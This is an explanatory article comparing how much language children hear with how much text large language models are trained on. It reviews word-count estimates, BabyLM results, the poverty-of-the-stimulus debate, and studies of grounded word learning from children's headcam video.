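# The data gap between children and large language models

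## How much less language do children get than language models?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to produce language by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing. Children learn to talk from the speech around them, and they get far less language than the models do. This difference is the data gap. It is so wide that researchers express it in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A gap of five orders of magnitude means that the model got 100,000 times as much language as the child. How children learn so well from so little language is an old question in linguistics and psychology. Language models have sharpened it, because they are the first machines to use language fluently and they need vastly more of it than children do.

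In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023), Michael C. Frank, a developmental psychologist at Stanford University, estimated that children get four or five orders of magnitude less language than large language models. He found this puzzling because even a child who has heard much less language than most can go to school, listen to the rules of a new board game, and play it. A model trained on a similar amount of language would, according to Frank, produce incoherent autocomplete at best. It would lack in-context learning, the ability to pick up a new task from instructions or a few examples in the prompt (the text a user types in) without further training. Large models have this ability, which Frank took to emerge only with very large amounts of training data.

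### The arithmetic

Developers measure training text in tokens. A token is a word, a part of a word or a punctuation mark, and in English it averages about three quarters of a word. Frank compared tokens with words without converting between them, which inflates every ratio by about a third. That difference is small when the gap is measured in factors of ten.

His upper bound for a child is about a million words a month, counting everything that people say around the child. At that rate, a child hears 60 million words by age five and a little over 200 million by age 20. Reading two or three books a week, at 100,000 words each, adds more than ten million words a year. After 10 to 15 years of this, a well-read 20-year-old has heard and read something like 400 million words in total. The lower bound, for children who grow up with little talk around them, is 100,000 words a month, or about six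 million by age five.

For the models Frank gave 500 billion tokens for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, a trillion for Chinchilla, a 2022 model from DeepMind, and 3.6 trillion for an industry model whose training-set size had leaked. The figures for GPT-3 and Chinchilla need a small correction. OpenAI collected about 500 billion tokens for GPT-3 but trained the model on only about 300 billion, and DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion. Neither change is as large as a factor of two. Growth has mattered much more: Meta trained Llama 3.1, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. Dividing Frank's figures and Meta's by his estimates of human experience gives these ratios:

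| Model | Training tokens | Ratio to a five-year-old who has heard 60 million words | Ratio to a five-year-old who has heard 6 million words | Ratio to a well-read 20-year-old (400 million words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 500 billion | 8,300 | 83,000 | 1,250 |
| Chinchilla | 1 trillion | 17,000 | 170,000 | 2,500 |
| Leaked industry model | 3.6 trillion | 60,000 | 600,000 | 9,000 |
| Llama 3.1 | 15 trillion | 250,000 | 2,500,000 | 37,500 |

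The estimate of "four or five orders of magnitude" fits GPT-3 and Chinchilla well. For Llama 3.1, the gap is more than five orders of magnitude for a five-year-old, and more than six for a child who hears little. The gap has grown because training sets grew thirtyfold in four years, while children hear about as much as they did in 2020. In *Bridging the data gap between children and AI models*, Frank (2025) accordingly widened his range to at least three or four orders of magnitude and sometimes as many as six.

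### Where the child figures come from

No one has a full record of what a child hears, so researchers record a sample of talk, work out the words per hour, and multiply by the hours a child spends around people talking. The result depends heavily on which hours they record. In *What exactly is Universal Grammar, and has anyone seen it?*, Dąbrowska (2015) used a collection of recordings from Manchester in which children heard an average of 3,600 words an hour. She assumed eight hours of exposure a day from age one to age five, or 11,680 hours, which gives just over 42 million words. She considered this estimate conservative and offered it as proof that children get "vast amounts of language experience", against linguists who hold that they learn from very little. But 42 million words is tiny compared with the trillion tokens used to train Chinchilla.

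Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, uses a much lower rate, 1,537 words an hour, but a longer day, with 365 waking hours a month. That makes about 561,000 words a month, or 34 million by age five. The two hourly rates differ by more than a factor of two, probably because researchers often record parent and child playing together, when there is more talk than in an ordinary hour at home.

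Day-long recorders avoid that problem. Software then estimates from the recording how many words adults spoke. Among the 84 children in *Growing Up in a Digital World*, a study of two-year-olds, the estimates ranged from 4,228 to 34,418 adult words a day, with a mean of 17,267. That is roughly 130,000 to just over a million words a month, with a mean of about 525,000. This sample covers almost the whole range between Frank's lower and upper bounds, and its mean is close to the rate he adopted in 2026. But a recording can fall on an unusually quiet or busy day, so the lasting differences between these families are probably smaller than the eightfold spread suggests.

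Other estimates are similar. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) lists three for the first five years of life: 15 to 55 million words from Betty Hart and Todd Risley's home recordings, 10 to 35 million from a 2017 study by Gilkerson and colleagues, and Frank's own 6 to 60 million. These totals extrapolate from short samples to years of speech. *The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project* (Raviv, Hasenfratz and colleagues, 2026) notes that naturalistic datasets typically contain between a few hours and a few dozen hours per household. The near-daily recordings behind *The Richness of Experience* (Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues, 2026) instead yielded a direct count of roughly 6 to 27 million words per child.

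Bergelson et al. (2023) found that socioeconomic status did not explain differences in how much adult talk children heard. Their study, *Everyday language input and production in 1,001 children from six continents*, drew on more than 40,000 hours of audio from children up to the age of four.

It is harder to decide whether to count overheard speech, which Frank's bounds include. In the groups that researchers have compared, children hear more talk between adults than talk addressed to them, so leaving out overheard speech would widen the gap with language models by a factor of two or three. Among the Tseltal, a Mayan people of southern Mexico, young children hear only a few minutes an hour of speech addressed to them, around a third of the North American figure. Yet in *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words*, Foushee and Srinivasan (2024) found that Tseltal infants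 knew common nouns, and also greeting terms that they could have learned only by overhearing. That is a good reason to count overheard speech, even if a child learns less from an overheard sentence than from one spoken to her.

### The 92,000-year figure

Some writers express the gap in years. In the press release *Brains over Bots* (2025), the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics said that a human would take 92,000 years to learn language at ChatGPT's rate. The release accompanied *Constructing language* by Rowland, Westermann and colleagues (2026), which proposes a framework for theories of how children acquire language rather than reporting a new measurement of what they hear. The institute gave neither a rate of hearing nor the size of a training set, but given the 92,000-year figure, either can be calculated from the other.

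At a million words a month, a person would hear 1.1 trillion words in 92,000 years. At 100,000 words a month, they would hear 110 billion. Hearing 500 billion tokens, the size of the GPT-3 dataset, in that time would take about 450,000 words a month, which is a middling estimate for a child. The 92,000-year figure is therefore reasonable for a model of GPT-3's generation but far too low for a more recent one. Fifteen trillion tokens would take 1.25 million years at a million words a month, and 12.5 million years at Frank's lower rate of 100,000.

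A rival estimate has the same problem. *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language* (Hosseini, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2024) mentions 20,000 human years' worth of text for some models. At the 3 to 11 million words a year it cites for children, this implies a training set of 60 to 220 billion words. The two estimates in years can both be right, for different models and different children, but they are hard to interpret without knowing which model and how many words a year each assumes.

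### What might explain the gap

Frank offered three possible explanations and did not choose among them. Evolution may have equipped infants with some basic concepts, or with constraints on how they learn. Children can also see, touch and taste the things people talk about, while a model gets mostly text. And much of the language children hear comes from conversations they take part in, with adults who sometimes simplify what they say.

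He cautioned that part of the apparent difference may come from the tests, since researchers usually give children simple tasks with plenty of support and give models complex reasoning tasks. He still expected fairer comparisons to show a gap, because human adults pass most of the tests that researchers set for models despite having encountered far less language than the models have.

### Two meanings of "data-hungry"

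People who call language models data-hungry may mean that the models need a lot of data to become competent in the first place, which is what the ratios above measure. They may also mean that an already trained model needs a lot of data to learn a new task. A model could in principle learn new tasks from very little data even if its initial training was very inefficient. Frank's board game example involves both kinds of learning. The child needs only a few sentences of rules to learn the game, and she needed only a few million words to reach the point where a few sentences were enough.

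Models have improved a lot at new tasks since 2023. One test of this, ARC-AGI-3, uses unfamiliar games that come without instructions. In November 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, verified a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, thinks that trained models still need far too much data for each new skill. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, a post from June 2026, he points to the companies that sell expert examples to AI developers. He says each skill takes at least hundreds of human experts, who write sample solutions and marking schemes, whereas an educated person does not need 100 different professors to learn another programming language. The model then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts a task many times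 and training strengthens whatever worked. A model may attempt a textbook problem hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might do it once or twice.

The game scores do not refute him, because working out the rules of a small game in one session is different from doing a lawyer's or an analyst's job reliably, and it is not possible to tell from a test score how much similar practice the training included. But the scores do make it hard to maintain that trained models always need large amounts of data to learn something new.

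### Why AI researchers care

Frank's practical argument was that developers have improved their models by adding text, and there is a real risk that they will run out of good text. The alternative is to improve sample efficiency, which is how much a learner gains from a given amount of data. Frank observed that this had not been a priority because the field had embraced scale as the way to better performance.

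Patel doubts that sample efficiency in training has improved much since. He assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or some 200 million tokens by adulthood, and he estimates that leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. He calls the difference close to a million-fold, which is true only toward the top of his range. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times a young adult's total, 100 trillion is 500,000 times, and 200 trillion is a million times. For a five-year-old who has heard 60 million words, the ratio reaches a million at 60 trillion tokens.

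An obvious reply is that bigger models learn more from the same data, so the gap may close as models grow. Patel answers with a formula from the research that produced Chinchilla. It describes a model's average prediction error, L, as a sum:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens. E is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. The other letters are constants the researchers fitted to their experiments, with α about 0.34 and β about 0.28.

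When a developer divides a fixed computing budget between size and data in the best way, the size term, A/N^α, is β/α times the data term, or about 0.8 times. If the model were then made infinitely large, the size term would vanish, and the data term could grow to 1.8 times its old value without increasing the total error. Because β is small, this would allow a large cut in data, by a factor of 1.8^(1/0.28), which is between eight and nine. Patel rounds it to ten. Even unlimited size would therefore remove only about one order of magnitude from a gap of five or six, and Patel concludes that humans are on a different scaling curve. The formula covers only models of the kind that the researchers trained, so it cannot be used to estimate how much data a different design or training method might save.

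It is less clear whether any of this matters commercially. No one could become a competent programmer if they first had to read every public code repository. An AI developer can train a model on all of them and spread the cost over billions of sessions, so, as Patel grants, the training can be extremely inefficient and still be profitable. He expects the inefficiency to matter in jobs that involve unfamiliar problems every day, and he counts software engineering among them. For such jobs, he says, the AI companies plan to automate AI research first and have the automated researchers work out how models can learn from less data.

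## What does a model learn from a child's amount of text, and does the shortfall point to innate structure?

To find out what children have that models lack, researchers can train different models on only as much language as a child gets and test what each one learns. If a model learns a piece of grammar this way, a child could in principle learn it from the same data without being born with it. Wilcox, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Bigger is not always better*, call such a result an existence proof, but add that it counts only if the model had no relevant advantage over the child. A model trained on trillions of words has a large advantage, since its data may contain thousands of examples of a construction that children hardly ever hear, and even linguistics textbooks that discuss it.

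Failures are harder to interpret because they can come from the model's data, design or training, or from the test. Most of the argument about innateness is over which of these caused the failure.

### BabyLM

The largest effort of this kind is BabyLM, a yearly competition that began in 2023. Entrants train a model on at most 10 million words in one track and at most 100 million in another. Other tracks add images or a teacher model. Ten million words is a low figure for what a child has heard by age five, and 100 million is more than Frank estimates any child has heard by then.

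*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes the 100-million-word corpus that the organisers supply. About 29 million of the words come from CHILDES, the main public archive of transcribed conversations with children. The rest is mostly children's stories, film subtitles, simplified Wikipedia articles and adult conversation. Since 2025, a model may go over its data only about ten times, because the organisers thought dozens or hundreds of repetitions were implausible for a child.

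The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of 67,000 minimal pairs such as this one:

- Mary likes her bike.
- Mary like her bike.

The model passes if it gives the first sentence a higher probability than the second, so guessing scores 50%. EWoK tests everyday knowledge in a similar way, by checking whether the model, given a situation, assigns a higher probability to a plausible continuation than to an implausible one.

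Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs*, collected BLiMP scores from several years of work. Three of the models show what ten times as much text is worth:

| Model | Score after 10 million words | Score after 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 66% | 75% |
| MiniBERTa | 73% | 80% |
| ELC-BERT | 80% | 85% |

Bazin and colleagues conclude that much of the learning happens within the first 10 million words and that further data adds surprisingly little. ELC-BERT's five-point gain looks small partly because the model had little room to improve. Individual human judges agree with the expected answer a little under 90% of the time, and the gain covered about half the distance between the model's first score and that figure.

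Changing the model and its training task has helped more than reordering the text. GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, has the best score in the retrospective, 86% after 100 million words. Its developers trained it both to predict the next word and to fill in words hidden in the middle of a passage. No entry in the 100-million-word track beat it in 2025. Ordering the text from easy to hard was again the most popular approach that year, but it has not brought consistent gains when people choose the order. Using the model's own errors to choose what it trains on has worked better. In the 10-million-word track, the 2025 winner on language tasks was trained by hiding the words it was worst at predicting. The 2026 edition added a track in English, Dutch and Chinese.

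The organisers also found a much bigger shortfall when they tried to test some skills by prompting the models. Models trained on so little text do not reliably show in-context learning. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier research in which the internal mechanism for it appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, roughly 40 to 80 times what a child in even a talkative family has heard by age five. So Frank was right about the board game, and a BabyLM model may be unable to learn one from its rules even when its grammar scores are within a few points of people's.

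### Training on one family's talk

*Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) used transcripts from BabyView, a collection of videos filmed from the child's point of view between the ages of 6 and 36 months, rather than a mixture of film subtitles and Wikipedia, which no child hears. The transcripts came from 20 English-speaking families and totaled 2.8 million tokens. The study trained models on each family's transcripts separately and on all the families' transcripts together.

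GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI design with 124 million parameters, scored an average of 55% on grammar pairs when trained on data from one of the 20 families. It scored 58% when trained on the largest family's dataset and 67% when trained on all 20 datasets. Its score on world knowledge stayed at chance, 50%, with any amount of the data.

The average family supplied 142,000 tokens, about what a child hears in a week at the rate Frank adopted in 2026. The whole collection is equivalent to four or five months of a child's input. A poor score after a week of English is not evidence that the learner is inefficient, so the study is best read as describing how learning starts.

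Feng and colleagues also trained the same models on 10 to 200 million tokens of synthetic conversations between children and adults, written by GPT-4. Scores on all four of their tests, including world knowledge, now rose steadily with each doubling of the data. They suggest that the synthetic talk is richer and more varied than real family talk. That may be right, but the two curves cover different amounts of data, since even the smallest synthetic set was more than three times the size of the real collection. GPT-4 was also trained on an enormous corpus, and its dialogues may pass on some of what it learned there.

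Families differ in what they talk about. To measure how much this matters, an October 2026 follow-up, *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (Feng and Frank, 2026), trained 144 models, each on a 100,000-word sample from one of 16 children. Every child's models predicted new talk from that child's home better than talk from the other homes, by 0.77 bits a word on average, which means they gave each word about 1.7 times as much probability. Nearly all of this advantage (95%) came from the 6% of words that had not appeared in the training sample, such as names and household terms. A simple model that counts sequences of up to five words produced much the same pattern.

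Mixing talk from up to 18 children, while keeping the total at 100,000 words, improved the models' prediction of the children's pooled speech but did not clearly improve their grammar. After 100,000 words the models have learned so little grammar that there is hardly any difference to detect. We therefore can't conclude from this result that one home teaches grammar as well as another, which would help explain why children from very different homes end up with the same grammar.

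### The argument for innate grammar

Noam Chomsky has argued since the 1960s that children could not learn grammar from what they hear unless they were born with constraints specific to language. Linguists call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. The sentences a child hears fit many possible rules, and few of those sentences exclude the wrong ones. Adults rarely tell children which sentences are ungrammatical, yet children end up with the right rules. Proponents argue that a general-purpose learner would have no reason to settle on those rules in particular, so children must have a built-in bias towards them.

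The standard example is the yes/no question. To turn "The dog can swim" into a question, a speaker moves "can" to the front. A child who hears only simple questions could infer either that the first auxiliary verb moves or that the main clause's auxiliary moves. The two rules give different questions for "The dog that is barking can swim". The main-clause rule gives "Can the dog that is barking swim?", while the first-auxiliary rule gives "Is the dog that barking can swim?" Children reliably learn the main-clause rule, although they rarely hear sentences that would show which rule is right. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* cites an earlier count that put such sentences at less than 0.1% of those addressed to children, and finds 0.22% in its own corpus.

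Even 0.1% is a fair number of sentences. If sentences average six words, a child who hears 30 million words hears five million sentences, and 0.1% of those is 5,000. The argument depends on these being too few, or too easy to misunderstand, for a learner with no bias to learn from.

Aditya Yedetore and colleagues tested this in 2023 by training two networks on 9.6 million words from CHILDES. One was a transformer, the design behind almost all large language models, and the other was an LSTM, an older design that processes a sentence word by word. Both mostly learned the wrong rule. According to Bazin and colleagues, the transformer followed the main-clause rule in 26% of cases and the LSTM in 15%.

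The 2026 assessment trained transformers on up to 100 million words and tested them on four constructions that linguists use in the argument. After 10 million words, the models did better than chance on all four, even though the researchers had removed every direct example they could find. That counts against the strongest nativist claim, that such input teaches nothing about these constructions. The models improved with more data on most of the constructions, but not on question formation, where they scored 56% after 10 million words, 54% after 50 million and 52% after 100 million. The original GPT-2, trained on 40 gigabytes of text, scored 79%, and GPT-5.4 scored over 90%. Question formation is therefore the best case for the nativists, since models learn it well only from amounts of text that no child gets.

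### Comparing a model's score with a child's

In one study listed in the same paper, children between about three and four and a half formed such questions correctly 38% of the time, and older children, up to nearly six, did so 80% of the time. The younger children almost certainly know more about questions than the transformer, even though it scored 52%. They had to produce the question themselves, and there are many ways to get it wrong. The model only had to give one of two finished sentences a higher probability, so guessing would have scored 50%.

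Frank warned that part of the gap might come from giving children easier tests than models. But grammar tests can be harder for children. Models choose between two sentences, while children have to speak or act out a scene with toys, and may fail because they are tired or have misunderstood the game.

A model can also score well on minimal pairs by using something simpler than grammar. In the 2026 assessment, a model that only counts sequences of up to five words, and so cannot represent a main clause, scored 61% on question formation after training on 10 million words, more than the transformer did. Some of the pairs must therefore contain local cues to the right answer, so a score in the fifties or low sixties is very weak evidence about whether a model has learned the rule.

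### Does a shortfall show that grammar is innate?

A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it favour some generalisations over others before it sees data. Every learner has one, because any finite set of sentences is consistent with infinitely many rules. When a transformer learns less than a child from the same sentences, it probably lacks some bias that the child has. That bias need not be specific to language, and children need not be born with it.

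The BabyLM scores suggest that part of the shortfall can be closed without building in any grammar. After training on 100 million words, GPT-2 scores 75% and GPT-BERT scores 86%. The main difference between them is that GPT-BERT was also trained to fill in hidden words.

The 2026 assessment also tested built-in biases in a small GPT-2 trained on 10 million words. One version was first trained on an artificial language of nested brackets. Another had a short memory that lengthened during training, based on a theory that children benefit from taking in only a little at a time. In a third, the researchers steered the model's attention along the grammatical structure of each sentence. This third model did best on broad tests of grammar and improved on question formation and on pronouns such as "herself". On the four disputed constructions as a whole, though, the differences between the models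 were small and inconsistent. The third model's results give nativists some support, but a parsing program had analysed every training sentence for it, which is help that no child gets.

### Supplying the missing bias

*Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (McCoy and Griffiths, 2023) made the most direct attempt to give a network a chosen bias. McCoy and Griffiths started with a program that generates artificial languages from a few building blocks, such as putting units in sequence or repeating them, and favors simple languages over complicated ones. They trained a copy of an LSTM on one of these languages and tested it on new strings. They then used the copy's errors to adjust the original network's starting weights so that the next copy would learn faster. After many thousands of rounds, the starting weights let the network learn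 simple languages quickly. From then on, they trained it in the ordinary way.

On 56 artificial languages that were new to it, the prepared network learned almost as efficiently as a symbolic program with the bias written into it. An unprepared network needed about ten times as many examples as the symbolic program. So a bias can reduce the data needed about tenfold, at least when it matches what is being learned.

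Preparation helped only slightly on English. McCoy and Griffiths trained both networks on 8.5 million words of parents' speech and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step. The prepared network reached 19.67 and the ordinary one 19.75. The benefit was larger with less text. Preparation lowered the perplexity of a small network trained on about 270,000 words from 57.4 to 51.2. The clearest gain in grammar was on recursion, where a phrase repeats inside a sentence, as in "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen". This is what one would expect from the building blocks. On one of the grammar tests, the two networks did equally well when the recursion items were removed.

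It is debatable whether this bias is even about language. Repetition and sequence matter just as much in music or in making a sandwich.

Tarshish and colleagues (2026) object in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning"* that the method gives the network a good starting point but no lasting bias. When they trained the prepared network for longer on the same 10 or 100 strings, it began to memorise them and got worse at predicting new ones. They also tested it on a language in which some number of As comes before the same number of Bs. After 1,000 examples with up to 16 As, the network got the length right up to 38 and then failed, whereas the symbolic program had learned the rule and could apply it at any length. McCoy and Griffiths had missed this because their score covered only the 25 most frequent strings.

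This is a serious objection to the claim that the network had acquired the symbolic program's bias. It matters less for the comparison with children, because they would lose count long before 38 and they hear new sentences every day instead of the same hundred.

### The nativist reply

Nativists can answer that nobody has yet demonstrated a model that learns the disputed constructions from a child's amount of data as well as a child does. Bazin and colleagues agree, though they take no side on innate grammar. They reject the claim that language models have refuted Chomsky, because models still need far more text than a child gets to score high across these tests. They also deny that the models' failures show that innate grammar is necessary.

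A second reply, available even if a model succeeds, is that machines may not learn the way children do. Cuskley, Woods and Flaherty (2024), in *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition*, compare using chatbots to understand human language with studying a Cessna to understand how birds fly. They accept that language models contradict the claim that nothing could learn anything like language without a language-specific endowment, but they think this tells us little about how people learn language. The same point applies to failures, so a nativist who dismisses GPT-5.4's success on question formation for this reason cannot cite GPT-2's failure as evidence.

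### Evolution and core knowledge

A broader argument treats evolution as training that took place before birth. A model starts from random numbers, while a child starts with a brain shaped by hundreds of millions of years of natural selection, so counting only the words the child hears leaves out most of the training. This is surely right about the general design of the brain. It is much less plausible as an account of detailed knowledge. The human genome has about three billion letters at two bits each, which comes to less than a gigabyte, and only part of it concerns the brain. Fifteen trillion tokens of text fill tens of thousands of gigabytes. Evolution could pass on a compact bias, like the one that McCoy and Griffiths put into their network's starting weights, but nothing resembling a training set. (They do not claim that people acquired their biases in the way the network did.)

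The bias could also be more about the world than about language. Elizabeth Spelke, a developmental psychologist at Harvard, holds that infants begin with "core knowledge", a few systems for dealing with things like objects, places, numbers and other people. Infants a few months old look longer when an object seems to pass through a solid barrier, as if they had expected it to stop. A child with such expectations has to learn which words go with objects and events she can already make sense of, while a model also has to learn from text alone that solid things block one another.

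The models' scores fit this idea better than they fit innate grammar. If small models mainly lacked grammar, they should do worst on grammar, but they do best on it, except on question formation. GPT-BERT gets 86% of BLiMP's pairs right, while the 2025 BabyLM entries scored close to chance on everyday knowledge. But infants also spend months watching things fall, roll and collide before they understand many words, so a model that has seen none of this would do badly on everyday knowledge whether children are born with Spelke's systems or learn the same things by watching.

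## Do sights, sounds and conversation make up for the missing words?

By the time a child understands "ball", she has dropped and chewed balls, and someone has probably said the word while handing her one. Researchers use the term grounding for linking words to what a learner sees, hears, touches or does. If children learn language largely through grounding, a comparison of word counts covers only a small part of the child's data but nearly all of the model's.

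### Counting what a child sees

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, makes this argument by counting bytes. In a March 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours (57.6 million seconds) and that the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes a second, which comes to about 1.2 × 10^15 bytes. He compared this with 10^13 tokens of training text at two bytes each, or 2 × 10^13 bytes. On these figures, the child has taken in more than 50 times as much data as the model.

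Nearly everything depends on the 20 megabytes. By 2026 LeCun was using a much lower figure. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he told an audience in Paris that a four-year-old's visual input and all the text on the internet each come to about 10^14 bytes. Estimates from neuroscience can be lower still. *The restless brain*, a review of the brain's spontaneous activity, says that about a million bits a second leave the retina and only 10,000 reach the layer of the visual cortex where the signal arrives. Over the same 16,000 hours, the estimates give these totals:

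| Estimate | Bytes per second | Total by age four |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun on the Lex Fridman Podcast | 20 million | 1.2 × 10^15 |
| LeCun in The Next Web | 1.7 million (implied) | 10^14 |
| *The restless brain*, leaving the retina | 125,000 | 7 × 10^12 |
| *The restless brain*, reaching the visual cortex | 1,250 | 7 × 10^10 |

The child has either far more data than the model or far less, depending on where along the nerve one counts.

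Bytes are also a poor measure of what there is to learn. At LeCun's first rate, an hour spent looking at the ceiling supplies 72 gigabytes, nearly twice the text that OpenAI used to train GPT-2. Fridman objected that language is already compressed, so a byte of text may carry much more useful information than a byte of video. LeCun answered that language is only an approximate description of the world and that most of our knowledge comes from dealing with the world directly. That may well be true of physical skills such as loading a dishwasher, but the data gap is about language. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* adds that any such comparison should count the images that the leading models train on and include people who are blind or deafblind.

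### Children born blind

The standard objection to the argument that sight makes up for the missing words is that blind children learn language too. Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman found in *Language and Experience* (1985) that children born blind acquired language largely on schedule and made sense of words for seeing. One girl took "look" to mean exploring with her hands. When an adult asked her to look up, she raised her hands, whereas sighted children wearing blindfolds raised their faces.

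Most blind children have a vocabulary delay, according to *Early Production of Imperceptible Words*, which compared 36 children born blind with sighted children who said the same number of words. The blind children averaged 32 months of age and the sighted ones 24, though the difference doesn't measure the delay precisely because the sighted sample stopped at 30 months. Grammar is less affected. Children whose impairment lies in the eyes rather than the brain handle even complex sentences about as well as sighted children do, according to the review *Autistic-Like Features in Visually Impaired Children*. But blind children start using pronouns productively only at around four, and often swap "I" and "you".

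Blind children miss nearly all of the data LeCun counts, whichever estimate is right, yet the effects are a delay in vocabulary and some trouble with pronouns. If vision made up for a 100,000-fold shortage of words, losing it should do much more damage.

The usual reply is that blind children have other senses. They can handle a cup, hear it land on the floor and feel themselves being lifted as someone says "up". Their parents also adapt. *Moving, Seeing, Hearing, Smelling and Tasting* reports that parents often state their feelings and intentions more explicitly to blind infants, and *Story discourse and use of mental state language* found that mothers reading to school-aged children with severe visual impairment put more description into their comments. This is a good defence of grounding, but it undermines the argument from bytes, because if touch and a more talkative parent can replace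 input from the optic nerve, a fairly small amount of the right experience is enough.

### Models that watch through a child's eyes

Researchers can test grounding directly by giving a model what a child sees as well as what she hears. The best-known attempt, published by Wai Keen Vong and colleagues in 2024, used 61 hours of video from a head-mounted camera that a boy named Sam wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. That is about five days of a toddler's waking life. One network turned still frames into lists of numbers, and another did the same for the transcribed speech. Training made the numbers for a frame more similar to those for the words spoken at that moment, and made the numbers for mismatched pairs less similar.

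The researchers then gave the model a word and four pictures and asked it to pick the matching picture. It was right 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Scientific American's *A Camera-Wearing Baby Taught an AI to Learn Words* notes that it did very well on "sand" and "car" but no better than chance on "hand" and "room", a pattern that differs from which words children find easy or hard. The test also covered only nouns for visible things, not verbs or grammar. Within those limits the result is impressive. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images, scored only 67% on the same test, partly because some frames are ambiguous.

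The result from one child might have been luck, so Vong and Lake (2026), in *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning*, repeated the work with all three children in the same video collection, using software to transcribe about 500 hours. On 41 common nouns, the best models scored 51%, 49% and 43%, again with chance at 25%. Training on all of Sam's video, about three and a half times as much material as the original portion, raised the score on the earlier test only from 57% to 63%.

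The lowest score came from a child whose parents, in her recordings, often talked to each other about things out of view. Only about 4% of her frames closely matched the words spoken over them, compared with nearly 8% of Sam's. The models also apparently learned what objects look like in one child's home more than what they look like in general. When tested on ordinary photographs of objects on a white background, Sam's models scored 36% to 37%, and the other children's averaged 30% and 28%.

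A tougher benchmark followed in May 2026. *EgoBabyVLM* (Lin, Rust and colleagues, 2026), a Meta project with Frank among the authors, trained models on 863 hours of headcam video from BabyView, the source of the family transcripts in *Baby Scale*. In its test, the model has to match words and sentences with new pictures, using vocabulary from its own training data, including rare words. Guessing scores 50%. The researchers trained one type of model to match pictures with sentences, as Vong's did, and another to write captions. They kept the amount of data roughly equal across sources.

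| Training data | Matching model | Captioning model |
|---|---|---|
| Children's headcam video | 53.6% | 50.5% |
| Instructional videos | 56.1% | 51.5% |
| Captioned images | 66.5% | 61.9% |
| Captioned images, 75% of captions shuffled | 61.2% | 50.9% |

Both models learned almost nothing from headcam video that the test could detect. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the loose connection between what people say around a child and what is in front of her. The shuffled-caption results support this explanation, since accuracy fell steadily as more captions were paired with the wrong image. But the matching model still scored 61% when three quarters of its captions were shuffled, so it can evidently learn from very noisy data. Either the connection between words and images is even weaker in headcam video, or something else about the video hinders learning, such as blurred frames and five-word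 utterances.

Lin and colleagues also tested whether pictures improve a model's language and found that they did not. After training with BabyView's images, the text half of the matching model fell from 72.4% to 71.4% on language tests, and the text half of the captioning model fell from 58.8% to 54.6%.

BabyLM's image track has been just as discouraging. Entrants may train on 50 million words of plain text and 50 million words of captions with their images. No entry beat the organisers' own models in 2024, and in 2025 only one team entered. Charpentier and colleagues report that its model scored 19.9 overall, against 31.1 for the better of the organisers' two image models and 36.2 for a plain GPT-2 trained on text alone. The overall score averages language tasks with measures of human-likeness, such as how well a model's predictions match people's reading times. One entry, built to run on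 small devices, is weak evidence, and the organisers concede that the image data they supplied may have held entrants back.

So nobody has yet shown that sights reduce the number of words a model needs to learn grammar. That fits with the fact that blind children's grammar barely suffers. Sights may still help sighted children, since these models cannot do most of what a child does with them. The models receive isolated frames, and they cannot follow a pointing finger or reach for the thing someone has just named.

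Finding words is easier for the models, because they train on transcripts, where spaces separate the words and each word is spelled the same way every time. Infants hear a continuous stream of sound in which the same word changes with the speaker, the speed, the mood and the noise in the room, as Räsänen (2026) describes in *Computational modeling of early language learning from acoustic speech and audiovisual input*. Intonation and pauses give infants some help that a transcript lacks, but infants still have to find the words before they can learn from them.

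### What conversation could add

Parents do much of this work for the child. They use short sentences and repeat themselves. They also tend to talk about whatever the child is already looking at, which the developmental psychologist Michael Tomasello considers central to learning words. In a 1986 experiment, he and Michael Farrar found that toddlers learned a new word better when the adult named something they were already attending to than when the adult tried to redirect their attention.

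Conversation can also supply corrections. Eve Clark, a linguist at Stanford, and Michelle Chouinard reported in 2003 that parents often respond to a child's mistake by saying the same thing correctly. A parent might answer "I falled" with "You fell?", for example. This weakens the nativist premise that children rarely find out which sentences are wrong, though researchers still disagree about how much children use these corrections.

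Children also choose what to learn about. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, has long compared them to scientists who run experiments, and she regards language models mainly as a way of passing on what people have already found out. LeCun similarly describes infants of about eight months throwing one toy after another from their high chairs to see whether it falls. In a recent study of picture-book reading, Chen Yu of the University of Texas at Austin tracked the gaze of toddlers and their parents. *Baby Geniuses* (Oppenheimer, 2026) reports that the toddlers learned words more efficiently when they did the pointing than when they followed a parent's lead. But toddlers may point at the pictures that interest them most, and might have learned those words anyway.

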